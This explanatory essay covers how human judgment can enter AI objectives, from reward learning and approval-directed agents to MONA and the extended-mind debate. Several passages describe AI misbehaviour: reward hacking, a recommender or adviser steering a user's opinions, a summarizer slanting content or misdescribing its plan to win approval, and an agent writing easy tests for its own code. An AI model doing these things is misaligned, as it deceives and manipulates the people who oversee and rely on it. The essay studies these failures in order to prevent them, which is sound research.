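# Designing objectives in which human judgment is a constitutive part

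## Background: objectives, feedback and the person who gives it

AI developers usually fix a goal and then build or train a system to pursue it. Some methods in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, leave part of the goal open and let a person's continuing judgment fill it in. The person may rate each action the system proposes, or react to its behaviour as it happens. Or only the person may know the goal, so the system has to infer it from what the person does. In each case, what counts as success depends, at least in theory, on judgments the person has not yet made when the system starts.

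A system's *objective* is whatever its training or planning treats as success. The *overseer* is the person, or assisted group of people, whose judgment the objective uses. Most of these methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and use its vocabulary.

### Reward, return and horizon

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* takes an action, and its *environment* responds with a new situation and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so the agent collects more reward.

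*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. At each step the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, the reward is −3, because somebody has to rescue the robot. The chapter leaves the remaining quantities open, so we assume that waiting brings in one can per step, that searching brings in three but runs a high battery down to low, and that searching on a low battery always ends in a rescue.

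What the robot should do on a low battery depends on how much later rewards count. The quantity that training maximizes is the expected *return*, a discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Over two steps, waiting twice returns $1 + \gamma$, while recharging and then searching returns $0 + 3\gamma$. Both leave the battery low, so the same choice recurs, and recharging is better whenever $3\gamma > 1 + \gamma$, that is, when $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy recharges (2.7 against 1.9). At $\gamma = 0$, which the textbook calls "myopic", the best policy never recharges, because recharging earns nothing at the step where it happens.

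The *optimization horizon* is the number of future steps that count when training or planning evaluates the present action. A discount rate shortens it by giving later steps less and less weight, and a designer can also cut it off after a fixed number of steps. The horizon affects how actions are scored and doesn't limit what the agent can do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-horizon training, points out that language models produce coherent paragraphs even though they learn only to predict the next token.

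### Why designers stopped writing the whole objective in advance

The can robot is rewarded for collecting cans, but whoever bought it presumably wanted a tidy office. A robot that tipped its own bin onto the floor and picked everything up again would earn a high reward while failing to keep the office tidy. Similarly, the textbook warns that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. It recommends rewarding only what you actually want, which in chess is winning.

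That works because somebody has already defined winning. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue that most real tasks have no such definition, because the user has only an implicit understanding of what the task is for. In their account, designers also want solutions that no human would have thought of, such as the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, but they don't want an agent that exploits a bug in the simulator. Both are surprising ways to get a high score, and a written score cannot separate them unless its author foresaw the bug. The unwanted kind is usually called *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it.

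The worry that a machine will pursue a purpose its designers did not want is older than the field. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory whose machines run for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The paper also retells the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that designers had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

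That conclusion applies only when the machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before it has finished. Read this way, Wiener leaves two possible safeguards, getting the purpose exactly right or keeping somebody in a position to interfere. He had doubts about the second as well. An off switch is not enough, because human action depends on feedback, and a person who doesn't know what the machine is doing won't know when to press it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. Checkers programs of the time could already beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Any scheme that relies on a human overseer must therefore give that person enough information, early enough for them to intervene.

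Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, turned the warning into a case against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people supply a fixed, known objective and the machine optimizes it. He argues that outside the laboratory, people are very unlikely to write the objective down completely and correctly, and that a more capable machine will pursue the written version more effectively, taking steps in advance to protect it if necessary. He traces the mistake to AI researchers applying our definition of human intelligence to machines. We call people intelligent if their actions tend to achieve their objectives, but we want machines that achieve *our* objectives. Because those objectives are in us, the machine has to be uncertain about them.

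Russell's proposal differs from the standard model in that information flows from person to machine while the machine is running, "a binary coupling between machines and humans". Without this flow, uncertainty about the objective would make no difference, as Russell grants. A medical system that assigns equal probability to a patient caring most about living longer or about comfort could average the two and optimize the average, which is a fixed objective again. But if the patient can tell the system which matters more, a system that is still uncertain can do better by asking, while one that optimizes the fixed average would not use the answer.

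Russell's "very little chance" is a judgment about the world, not a theorem, and he keeps the standard model as a special case for tasks where people can specify everything that matters. Current practice seems to combine objectives written in advance, where designers can write them, with human judgment for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the later training of language models into instruction tuning, preference tuning on human judgments, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for domains where correctness can be checked.

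### Learning a reward from human comparisons

The direct way to use human judgment is to have a person supply every reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ruled this out as too expensive for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They trained a *reward model* instead, a second network that learns to predict the person's judgments and stands in for the person during training. Three processes run side by side:

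1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

To get from "this clip is better" to a number, the method adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, giving totals $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$, and assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

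$$\hat{P}(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}_1}}{e^{\hat{R}_1} + e^{\hat{R}_2}}$$

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and if one leads by 2, its chance is about 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea. Fitting the model means finding the predicted rewards that make the person's actual choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

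This formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy that must be validated on fresh comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

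People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the experiments with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. Leike and colleagues built a research programme on this result and on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Training language models from human feedback works in much the same way, with written answers in place of clips.

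In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that continuing to collect human comparisons while the agent learned stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The model could stand in for the person, but it worked better when the person kept giving feedback.

### The judge is part of the environment

Three schemes keep a person involved by design. In *approval*, the overseer rates how useful a proposed action is likely to be before seeing any results, and the rating serves as the reward. Farquhar and colleagues train agents this way. In an *assistance game*, the human and the machine share a reward function that only the human knows, and the machine has to act well while learning about it from the human's behaviour. With *live feedback*, the person's ratings, corrections and other reactions train the system while it acts. Christiano and colleagues found this impractical for their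 purposes. The schemes differ in whether the person's judgment defines success or is only evidence about a standard that would hold without it. Both roles differ from merely having the power to stop the machine.

The textbook treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The calculation of the reward must always be part of the environment, because it defines the task. A human overseer barely meets this condition, since an agent cannot set a person's opinion the way it sets its own motors but can easily influence it.

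The textbook suggests, in passing, giving the can robot a negative reward when somebody yells at it. The robot can reduce these penalties by not running into people's ankles, but also by working at night or by irritating the staff for so long that they stop complaining. The reward is the same in all three cases. Something like this already happens with language models, which can learn from human ratings to tell users what they want to hear. Russell raises a slower version, in which a machine gradually changes people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The extreme case is *wireheading*, where an agent takes over the reward signal itself.

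### Influence diagrams and control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to determine when a system has a reason to do any of this. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for the utility (whatever the agent maximizes), and nodes for the other relevant variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start.

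Their running example needs only three nodes. A recommender system chooses a post (the action), the post affects the user's opinion, and the reward is the user's clicks:

$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{opinion} \rightarrow \text{reward}, \qquad \text{action} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

The second path is the innocent one, on which people click posts that interest them. The first runs through the user's head.

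An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable, roughly, if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. The formal version counts only variables that the agent's action can affect, and it isolates the part of the score that comes through the variable in question. In an invented example for the diagram, a calm user clicks on 30% of posts and an agitated one on 60%, whatever the posts are about. Political posts agitate the user and other posts don't, so the best policy is to show political posts, which gets a click rate of 60%. If the user saw the political post but had the opinion that a non-political post would have left them with, the click rate would fall to 30%. The whole gain comes through the user's opinion, so the agent has a control incentive over it.

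Suppose instead that clicks depend only on the post, so that the arrow from opinion to reward disappears. Political posts may still agitate people, but this is a side effect that doesn't change the reward, so the agent has no incentive to produce it. The opinion the user held *before* seeing any posts is a third case. That opinion may well affect clicks, and the agent would gain from being able to set it, but no arrow leads to it from the agent's action.

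Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive over a variable exactly when some path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers on the arrows. If calm and agitated users clicked equally often, for example, there would be no incentive even though the path remained. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive, provided the diagram is right, but the presence of a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The method doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

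The agent's horizon matters here because today's post shapes the opinion behind tomorrow's clicks. If those clicks count towards today's choice, the agent can gain reward by changing the user's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives over its present and all later states and rewards, whereas an agent with a one-step horizon has them only over the present state and reward. Under approval, the present reward includes the overseer's rating, so the agent still has an incentive to make its action look better than it is. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study, adds that a short-horizon agent can still stumble on a hack that gives immediate reward.

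*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a toy model to measure how an adviser's patience affects the influence it builds over a human. Each round the human chooses between a hard task worth 1 point and an easy one worth 0, and alone would always choose the hard one. The adviser benefits from approval and can build influence over the choice, but incurs a penalty for doing so. With a discount factor of 0.6 it stops when its influence reaches one third; at 0.9 it stops at eight ninths, and at 0.99 it stops at about 0.99. The value guaranteed to the human in the worst case falls by the same amount, to two thirds of a point per round at 0.6 and one ninth at 0.9. If the adviser always echoes the human's own choice, the human still earns the full point every round, so the results don't reveal the loss of control. Patience matters in this model only because building influence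 carries a penalty; without one, even a myopic adviser would do it.

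## How to tell whether human judgment is part of an objective

Suppose a system summarizes news articles, and a reader marks each summary 1 for good or 0 for bad. The mark could have any of three roles, which look much the same to an outside observer.

If training uses a reader's mark of 1 or 0 on a summary as the score, the reader's judgment has a *constitutive role*, meaning that it partly defines success. Changing the mark from 1 to 0 turns a success into a failure, even if the summary stays the same. The reader can't get the score wrong, because there is no separate correct answer for it to match. A developer who regrets choosing that reader is criticizing the objective, not the accuracy of the score.

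Now suppose that success means an accurate summary, and the mark only helps the system find out whether it has written one. The judgment then has an *evidential role*. Say the system gives the summary a probability of 0.8 of being accurate before the reader sees it, and the reader is right 75% of the time, whether the summary is accurate or not. After a bad mark, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{bad mark}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.25}{0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.75} \approx 0.57$$

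The system's belief has fallen from 0.8 to 0.57, but the summary is as accurate as before. A second, independent reader of the same quality could lower the belief to 0.31 with another bad mark or raise it back to 0.8 with a good one. If somebody then checks the summary against the article and finds no mistakes, neither mark matters any more.

A person with a *corrective role* can stop or change what the system does but does not define what it aims at. Suppose the score counts the correct facts in each published summary, and the reader can block publication. The reader's judgment is not part of this objective, even though blocking a summary means the system gets no score for it. Blocking changes the outcome but not how outcomes are scored, so the same summary would have received its usual score if it had been published over the reader's objection.

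The score $S$ can depend on the outcome $o$ (everything that happens apart from the judgment) and on the judgment $j$. In the constitutive role, $S(o, j)$ changes with $j$ for at least some fixed $o$. In the other two roles, the score is just $S(o)$. An evidential judgment changes the probability the system assigns to each $o$, and a corrective judgment changes which $o$ happens.

One person can hold several roles at once, and the same mark can have different roles in different objectives. If a developer wants accurate summaries but trains a system on readers' marks, the developer is using the mark as evidence of accuracy, while the system's objective uses it as the score. This difference can lead to reward hacking, because a summary that reads well but is wrong meets the system's objective and not the developer's. The roles also create different incentives. A system whose objective is good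 marks has a control incentive over the mark whenever its actions can affect it, whereas one whose objective is accuracy gains nothing by forcing a good mark onto an inaccurate summary.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers of mind have argued since 1998 about a similar question, which is when something outside a person's head is part of their thinking rather than only connected to it. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers introduced Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook,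 because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

This rests on the *parity principle*, which holds that if a part of the world works in a way we would readily call cognitive if it happened inside the head, it is part of the cognitive process. "The Extended Mind" applies the principle to the video game Tetris, whose players rotate falling shapes on the screen partly to see whether they will fit. Rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000.

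They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto inside his skin but whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. He seems to believe something different from Otto even though nothing in his head is different, so the notebook must be part of the belief. The comparison is like changing the reader's mark while keeping the summary the same.

Clark and Chalmers think that another person can hold some of someone's beliefs, as the notebook does, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. A waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about which meals they like best, and Clark and Chalmers suggest in passing that this could even be a case of extended desire. An objective that includes a person's judgment is somewhat like this, except that the person supplies part of a machine's goal.

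Adams and Aizawa's 2010 reply, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, calls the central inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. *Coupling* means a continuing influence between two things, usually in both directions. Motor neurons are coupled to the muscles they control, but they are not part of those muscles, and a pencil doesn't start thinking about arithmetic because a mathematician is using it. Adams and Aizawa hold that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and in particular because it involves content that, unlike the words in a notebook, does not get its meaning from social convention. They concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive.

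Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, replies that neurons and muscles are both parts of a neuromuscular system, and that the right way to find a system's boundaries is to look at what is coupled to what. The two sides seem to have different wholes in mind. Neurons are part of the system that moves a limb but not part of a muscle, so whether something counts as a part depends on which whole is meant.

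The warning about coupling also applies to objectives, since users and a system can influence each other constantly without the users' judgment being part of the objective. For example, thousands of people might use a summarizing system all day, typing requests and reacting to the answers, while its developer trains it only to match a fixed set of reference summaries.

### The mutual manipulability test

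Kaplan, in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (2012), tried to get past the stalemate with a test that needs no definition of cognition. He took it from the philosopher Carl Craver's account of how neuroscientists decide what belongs to a mechanism. The test is whether a part and a whole are *mutually manipulable*, meaning that changing the part changes what the whole does, and vice versa.

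One of Kaplan's examples is the sense of touch. In the 1960s, researchers vibrated the skin of monkeys and found neurons that fired in time with the vibration. In 1998, another group trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons, and the monkeys did just as well. Kaplan requires both an experiment that changes the task and measures the neurons' response, like the first, and one that changes the neurons' activity and measures performance on the task, like the second, because either alone is weak evidence.

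The double requirement is meant to separate parts from background conditions. When experimenters roughly doubled or halved the gravitational force on people reaching for a target, the reaches went off course. But reaching does not change gravity, so gravity is not part of the mechanism, however strongly it affects the result. The test also excludes correlates. Brain scanners detect a rise in blood flow in active brain regions. This rise lags behind the neural activity, and Kaplan argues that preventing only the delayed rise would not change performance.

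Most of Kaplan's later argument concerns a 1995 experiment by Ballard and colleagues, in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. Instead of memorizing the pattern, they kept glancing back at it, often once before picking up a block and again before placing it. The task took about three times as long when they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. The eye movements therefore pass the test in both directions, and Kaplan counts them as part of the memory process.

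Krickel objected in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* (2020) that this counts too many things as parts. Arm movements would also qualify, since holding the subject's arms still disrupts the copying, and a new pattern makes the arms move differently. By the same reasoning, Otto's legs would be part of his finding the museum, and nobody in the debate wants to call that extended cognition. Krickel also noticed that Kaplan had left out Craver's requirement that the part lie within the whole in space and time. Without that requirement, tiredness and sleep would be parts of each other, because tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired.

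Her remedy is to count something as a component only if it remains one however the experimenter sets up the task. Subjects could describe the pattern aloud instead of moving blocks, so their arms would no longer count. The eye movements plausibly still would, though this is less obvious if people could feel the pattern with their fingers. The remedy also helps with the reader's marks. The reader's mouse passes Kaplan's test, because unplugging it stops the marks and a new summary sets it moving. But the reader could dictate the marks instead, so her remedy excludes the mouse and keeps the judgment, which is needed whatever the interface.

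Baumgartner and Wilutzky (2017) criticized the logic of the test in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* The test requires an experimenter to affect the part only by changing the whole. But a whole cannot change unless some of its parts do, so asking a subject to start copying blocks acts on the copying and its parts together. The same is true of brain processes, so on a strict reading the test identifies no parts of cognition, inside the head or outside it.

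A looser version could allow interventions that change a whole and its parts together, but the experimenter would then have to know already what the parts are. Given the same data, a believer in extended cognition will say that fixing the subject's gaze changed part of the copying, and a sceptic will say that it changed an outside cause. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that the choice of boundary is pragmatic, to be made on grounds such as simplicity and explanatory power.

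Kaplan and three co-authors replied in *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (Gillett, Whyte and colleagues, 2022). They accept that Kaplan should have kept the parthood requirement, and they present the test as a standard of evidence, not a definition of what a part is. They also adopt a revised test from *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021). It describes a process by its input and output, and counts whatever lies on the causal path between them as the parts. In the block-copying task, the input is the instructions and the starting arrangement, and the output is the subject's performance. Without ever having to act on "the whole", experimenters can supply the input and watch the eyes while the subject completes the copy, then hold the eyes still and see what happens to the copy.

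Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that this version makes a "part" just an intermediate cause, so it loses the distinction between parts and causes that Craver's original account was supposed to provide. They add that failing the revised test does not show that something isn't a part. Removing one kidney may leave the concentration of a person's blood unchanged because the other kidney compensates, yet both kidneys help to regulate it. Some philosophers would not mind treating parts as causes. Kirchhoff (2017), in *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension*, argues that causes can be genuine constituents in systems whose elements continuously affect one another.

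The 2022 defence preserves a usable experiment, but it doesn't settle where a mind ends. Objectives are easier in one respect, because a developer has usually written down how training computes the score. That scoring rule supplies the boundary, which answers Baumgartner and Wilutzky's objection that the boundary has to come from outside the experiment. Their objection still matters when we ask what counts as success in a trained network's own planning, because there may be no written rule to consult.

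### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a similar line for people who work alongside AI systems. Engineers and lawyers talk about a "human in the loop" or "on the loop", often without agreeing on what either phrase means. Baum and Laux define both by what would happen without the person:

- A human is *in* the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate.
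- A human is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override them. This role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch.

An older scale of automation has a level at which the computer acts only if a human approves, followed by one at which it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. On the scale, the second level is one step closer to autonomy. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because if the human does nothing, the first system does not act and the second does. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become. Somebody who watches and chooses not to intervene has made no causal difference to that decision, although they would have stopped a bad one.

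Switches differ in when the overseer can act. A *synchronous* overseer can intervene before a decision takes effect, an *asynchronous* one reviews logs afterwards and changes the system's future behavior, and an *anticipatory* one sets limits in advance and revises them from experience. The same driver can have different roles in one car. If the car needs confirmation to change lanes, the driver is a gate for lane changes. If it picks its own route unless overruled, the driver is a synchronous switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to step in, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has an anticipatory role.

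A separate question is whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the machine. If so, Baum and Laux call the arrangement complementary, and if the machine's representations partly make up the judgment, they call it hybrid. They treat this as a matter of degree. Combining it with the causal roles gives four cases:

| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A judge weighs a reoffending risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case | A surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display that shows otherwise invisible tissue boundaries |
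| Switch | An operator watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in on their own assessment | An intensive-care clinician can override an alarm system that has reshaped their sense of which patients are in danger |

The clinician's position worries them most, because overseeing the system requires some independence from it, and the clinician has lost that independence through long use.

They also argue that a gate does not guarantee oversight. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". This reads naturally as a requirement for a gate, but someone who approves everything unread could satisfy the wording. The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, which they take to mean a switch held by someone prepared and able to use it. If the same person has to be both gate and switch, they recommend independent review at another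 level of the organization, or tools that flag disagreements between the operator and an outside benchmark.

Baum and Laux's categories describe a person's role in a system's decisions, which can differ completely from their role in its objective. For example, an editor might have to approve every summary before publication, while the developer trains the system only to match reference summaries. The editor's role is constitutive in Baum and Laux's sense because nothing is published without approval, but the editor's judgment is not part of the objective. If summaries instead go out automatically and the developer retrains the system every night with readers' marks as the reward, Baum and Laux would class the readers as asynchronous and corrective, because no summary waits for them, even though their marks define success.

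The method of asking what would be different if the person's contribution were different still applies, and so does the contrast between complementary and hybrid judgment. A reader who knows the article only through the system's summary still defines the score, but most of the information the reader uses to judge the article comes from the system.

### A test for designers

A designer can adapt both halves of Kaplan's test, beginning with the scoring rule. The designer takes a finished summary, changes the reader's mark from 1 to 0 without altering the summary, and recomputes the score. If the score changes, the judgment has a constitutive role.

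A designer can get this wrong in two ways. The first is to let the 0 block publication, which changes the outcome and makes a corrective reader look constitutive. The second is to look at the system's estimate of its success instead of the score. A bad mark lowers the estimate in the evidential case too, from 0.8 to 0.57 in the example. If the designer can see only the estimate, they can give the system conclusive proof that the summary is accurate and then change the mark again. The estimate will then move only if the mark defines success, and not if the mark was just evidence of accuracy.

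The second half of the test is to vary what the system does and see whether the judgment responds. The designer can give the reader some accurate summaries and some with planted errors, in random order, and compare the marks. A reader who approves everything fails this test, even if their mark alone determines the score. A file of old marks also fails, because it can define success but can't react to anything new. If a reward model stands in for the reader, the designer has to check the reader's own judgment as well as the model's output, since that output will change from summary to summary even if the reader never sees them.

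Human judgment that passes both halves of the test is part of the objective, but the judge may be responding to the wrong things. Flattering the reader's politics could raise a summary's score as reliably as accuracy does.

The first half also assumes that there is a scoring rule to inspect. A network trained on readers' marks might have learned to aim for the marks, for accuracy, or for something else that correlated with both during training. As long as these aims favour the same outputs, its behaviour fits all of them, much as the block-copying data fit both sides' accounts of the eye movements. The designer can look for cases where the aims favour different outputs, such as an article containing an important fact that the reader is known to mark down as false. If the system has the article and can tell that the fact is true, leaving it out suggests that the system aims for the marks,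 while including it suggests that it aims for accuracy. A single case is weak evidence either way, and weaker still if the system can recognize that it is being tested.

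## Objectives made of approval for each action

An overseer can judge a finished result, such as a summary, or judge an action before its outcome is known. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed systems that take whichever action the overseer would rate highest. He called them *approval-directed agents* and contrasted them with goal-directed agents, which choose actions for the outcomes they lead to.

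His proposal has an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Each time Arthur has to act, the procedure is:

1. List the available actions.
2. For each one, estimate the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate.

If $V(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected value $\mathbb{E}[V(a)]$. Arthur uses an expectation because it usually can't be sure what Hugh would say. Hugh doesn't actually spend hours rating every action, since he could then do the job himself. Arthur might estimate the ratings by asking a system that answers questions in ordinary language, or by learning from examples of Hugh's past ratings.

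In chess, a goal-directed program plays the moves most likely to win, while Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think best after studying the position. Christiano accepted that the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions, because an action has to look good to both. But Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows to rate an action, whereas rating a whole future could mean judging societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. If Arthur has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh can work out which box is more likely to contain it given Arthur's evidence, without finding out where it is.

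Christiano later used the name *act-based agents* for a wider group, which includes systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that serve the user's short-term preferences. They all depend on what the user wants done next, not on a theory of what the user ultimately wants.

### A bridge that might collapse

Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose there is also a longer, safe road, and that Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Crossing is best if the bridge will hold, and the detour is best if it won't, so

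$$\mathbb{E}[V(\text{cross})] = 0.99, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(\text{detour})] = 0.01$$

Arthur crosses, and under this scheme would cross at any risk below one half, because the ratings don't measure how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

Graded ratings fix this. Suppose Hugh rates crossing 1 if the bridge will hold and 0 if it won't, and rates the detour 0.995 either way, since it only wastes a little time. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. The invented figure of 0.995 treats the delay as one two-hundredth as bad as a collapse, so Arthur takes the detour whenever the risk of collapse is above 1 in 200.

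Hugh could also ignore what only he knows and rate each action on Arthur's information. Then even all-or-nothing ratings work, because the detour is the best action for somebody who knows only that the risk is 1%, so it gets a rating of 1. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both, and that this is easier if Hugh understands what possibilities Arthur is considering.

### The easy and the hard problem of wireheading

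Approval is attractive mainly because it might remove an agent's reason to manipulate the overseer. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) explains this by splitting wireheading into two problems.

An agent that predicts its future reward and acts to maximize it can gain by tampering with whatever delivers the reward. Demski calls this the *easy problem of wireheading*. A known solution is an *observation-utility agent*, which scores each imagined future with its current utility function instead of predicting what that function will output later. If the can-collecting robot considers rewriting its counter to read one million, it evaluates that future with its current function, finds no extra cans, and assigns the plan no extra utility.

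The *hard problem* arises when the score has to reflect what a person wants. Nobody can write that down as a function, so the designer has to define it through something the person says or does, which the system can usually influence. If the function measures how satisfied the person will be, a plan that makes them easier to satisfy scores well even under the present, unedited function.

Approval-directed agents apply the same solution, with the present human in place of the present function. For example, a summarizing system might have two plans for the coming month. The reader will eventually give it an average mark of 0.8 if it writes honest summaries, but 1.0 if it slants them until the reader distrusts every other source. A system that maximizes future marks chooses the slanted summaries. But if the reader heard both plans described today, they might rate the honest one at 0.8 and the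 slanted one at 0.05, and an approval-directed system would choose the honest one.

This works only if the reader learns what the plan is. The system could describe the same month of slanted summaries as "adapting the summaries to the reader's interests" and get a much better rating. So relying on the present human's judgment should rule out plans to deceive the future human, provided the present human can recognize them, but it does not stop the system from deceiving the present human about the plan.

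Demski also asks whether anyone can trust a learned model of the human's evaluation, and how such a system could compete with one that plans ahead. The learned model is hard to avoid. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, notes that a person going about their day considers several plans per second, and estimates that useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations. The system would also express its plans in its own concepts, which an overseer may be unable to read.

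### MONA

In January 2025, Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can make an agent take account of the future. The optimization can count later rewards towards the present choice, or whoever sets the reward can give more for actions that seem likely to be useful later. MONA uses only the second.

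Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action with the highest expected return, which includes all the later rewards. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an approval term, so in state $s_i$ the agent learns to choose

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The estimate must not depend on what happens after the action. The overseer can still put a lot of effort into it, for example by commissioning research into the likely consequences or asking the agent to explain itself.

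MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the high score. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is harder to catch than a hack within one step, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no human has seen before. With MONA, the overseer doesn't have to detect the hack, because the agent earns nothing for setting one up unless the first step already looks good to the overseer.

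The proof of their theorem on control incentives follows the arrows in the influence diagrams. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a chain runs from the action through every later state to every later reward:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

All those rewards are part of the utility, so the agent has a control incentive over everything on the chain. Under MONA, the chain still exists in the world, but the later rewards are no longer part of the utility for this action, and no arrows lead from them to anything in that utility. The only remaining paths from the action to its utility run through $s_i$ to $r_i^I$ and to $r_i^A$, the approval the agent is about to get.

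The theorem is about incentives and doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks, because the first move of a hack may score well on its own. They also constructed a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and one looking two steps ahead earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward.

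### Tests that are too easy

In the team's programming experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to write ten tests for a coding problem and then a program to pass them. A second, fixed copy of the model checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward was the fraction of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The experiment represents, on a small scale, a future in which people depend on an AI system to help measure its own work.

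The team trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using ten random seeds for each method and the same rewards for both. The only difference was whether the program's reward also counted towards the earlier choice of tests.

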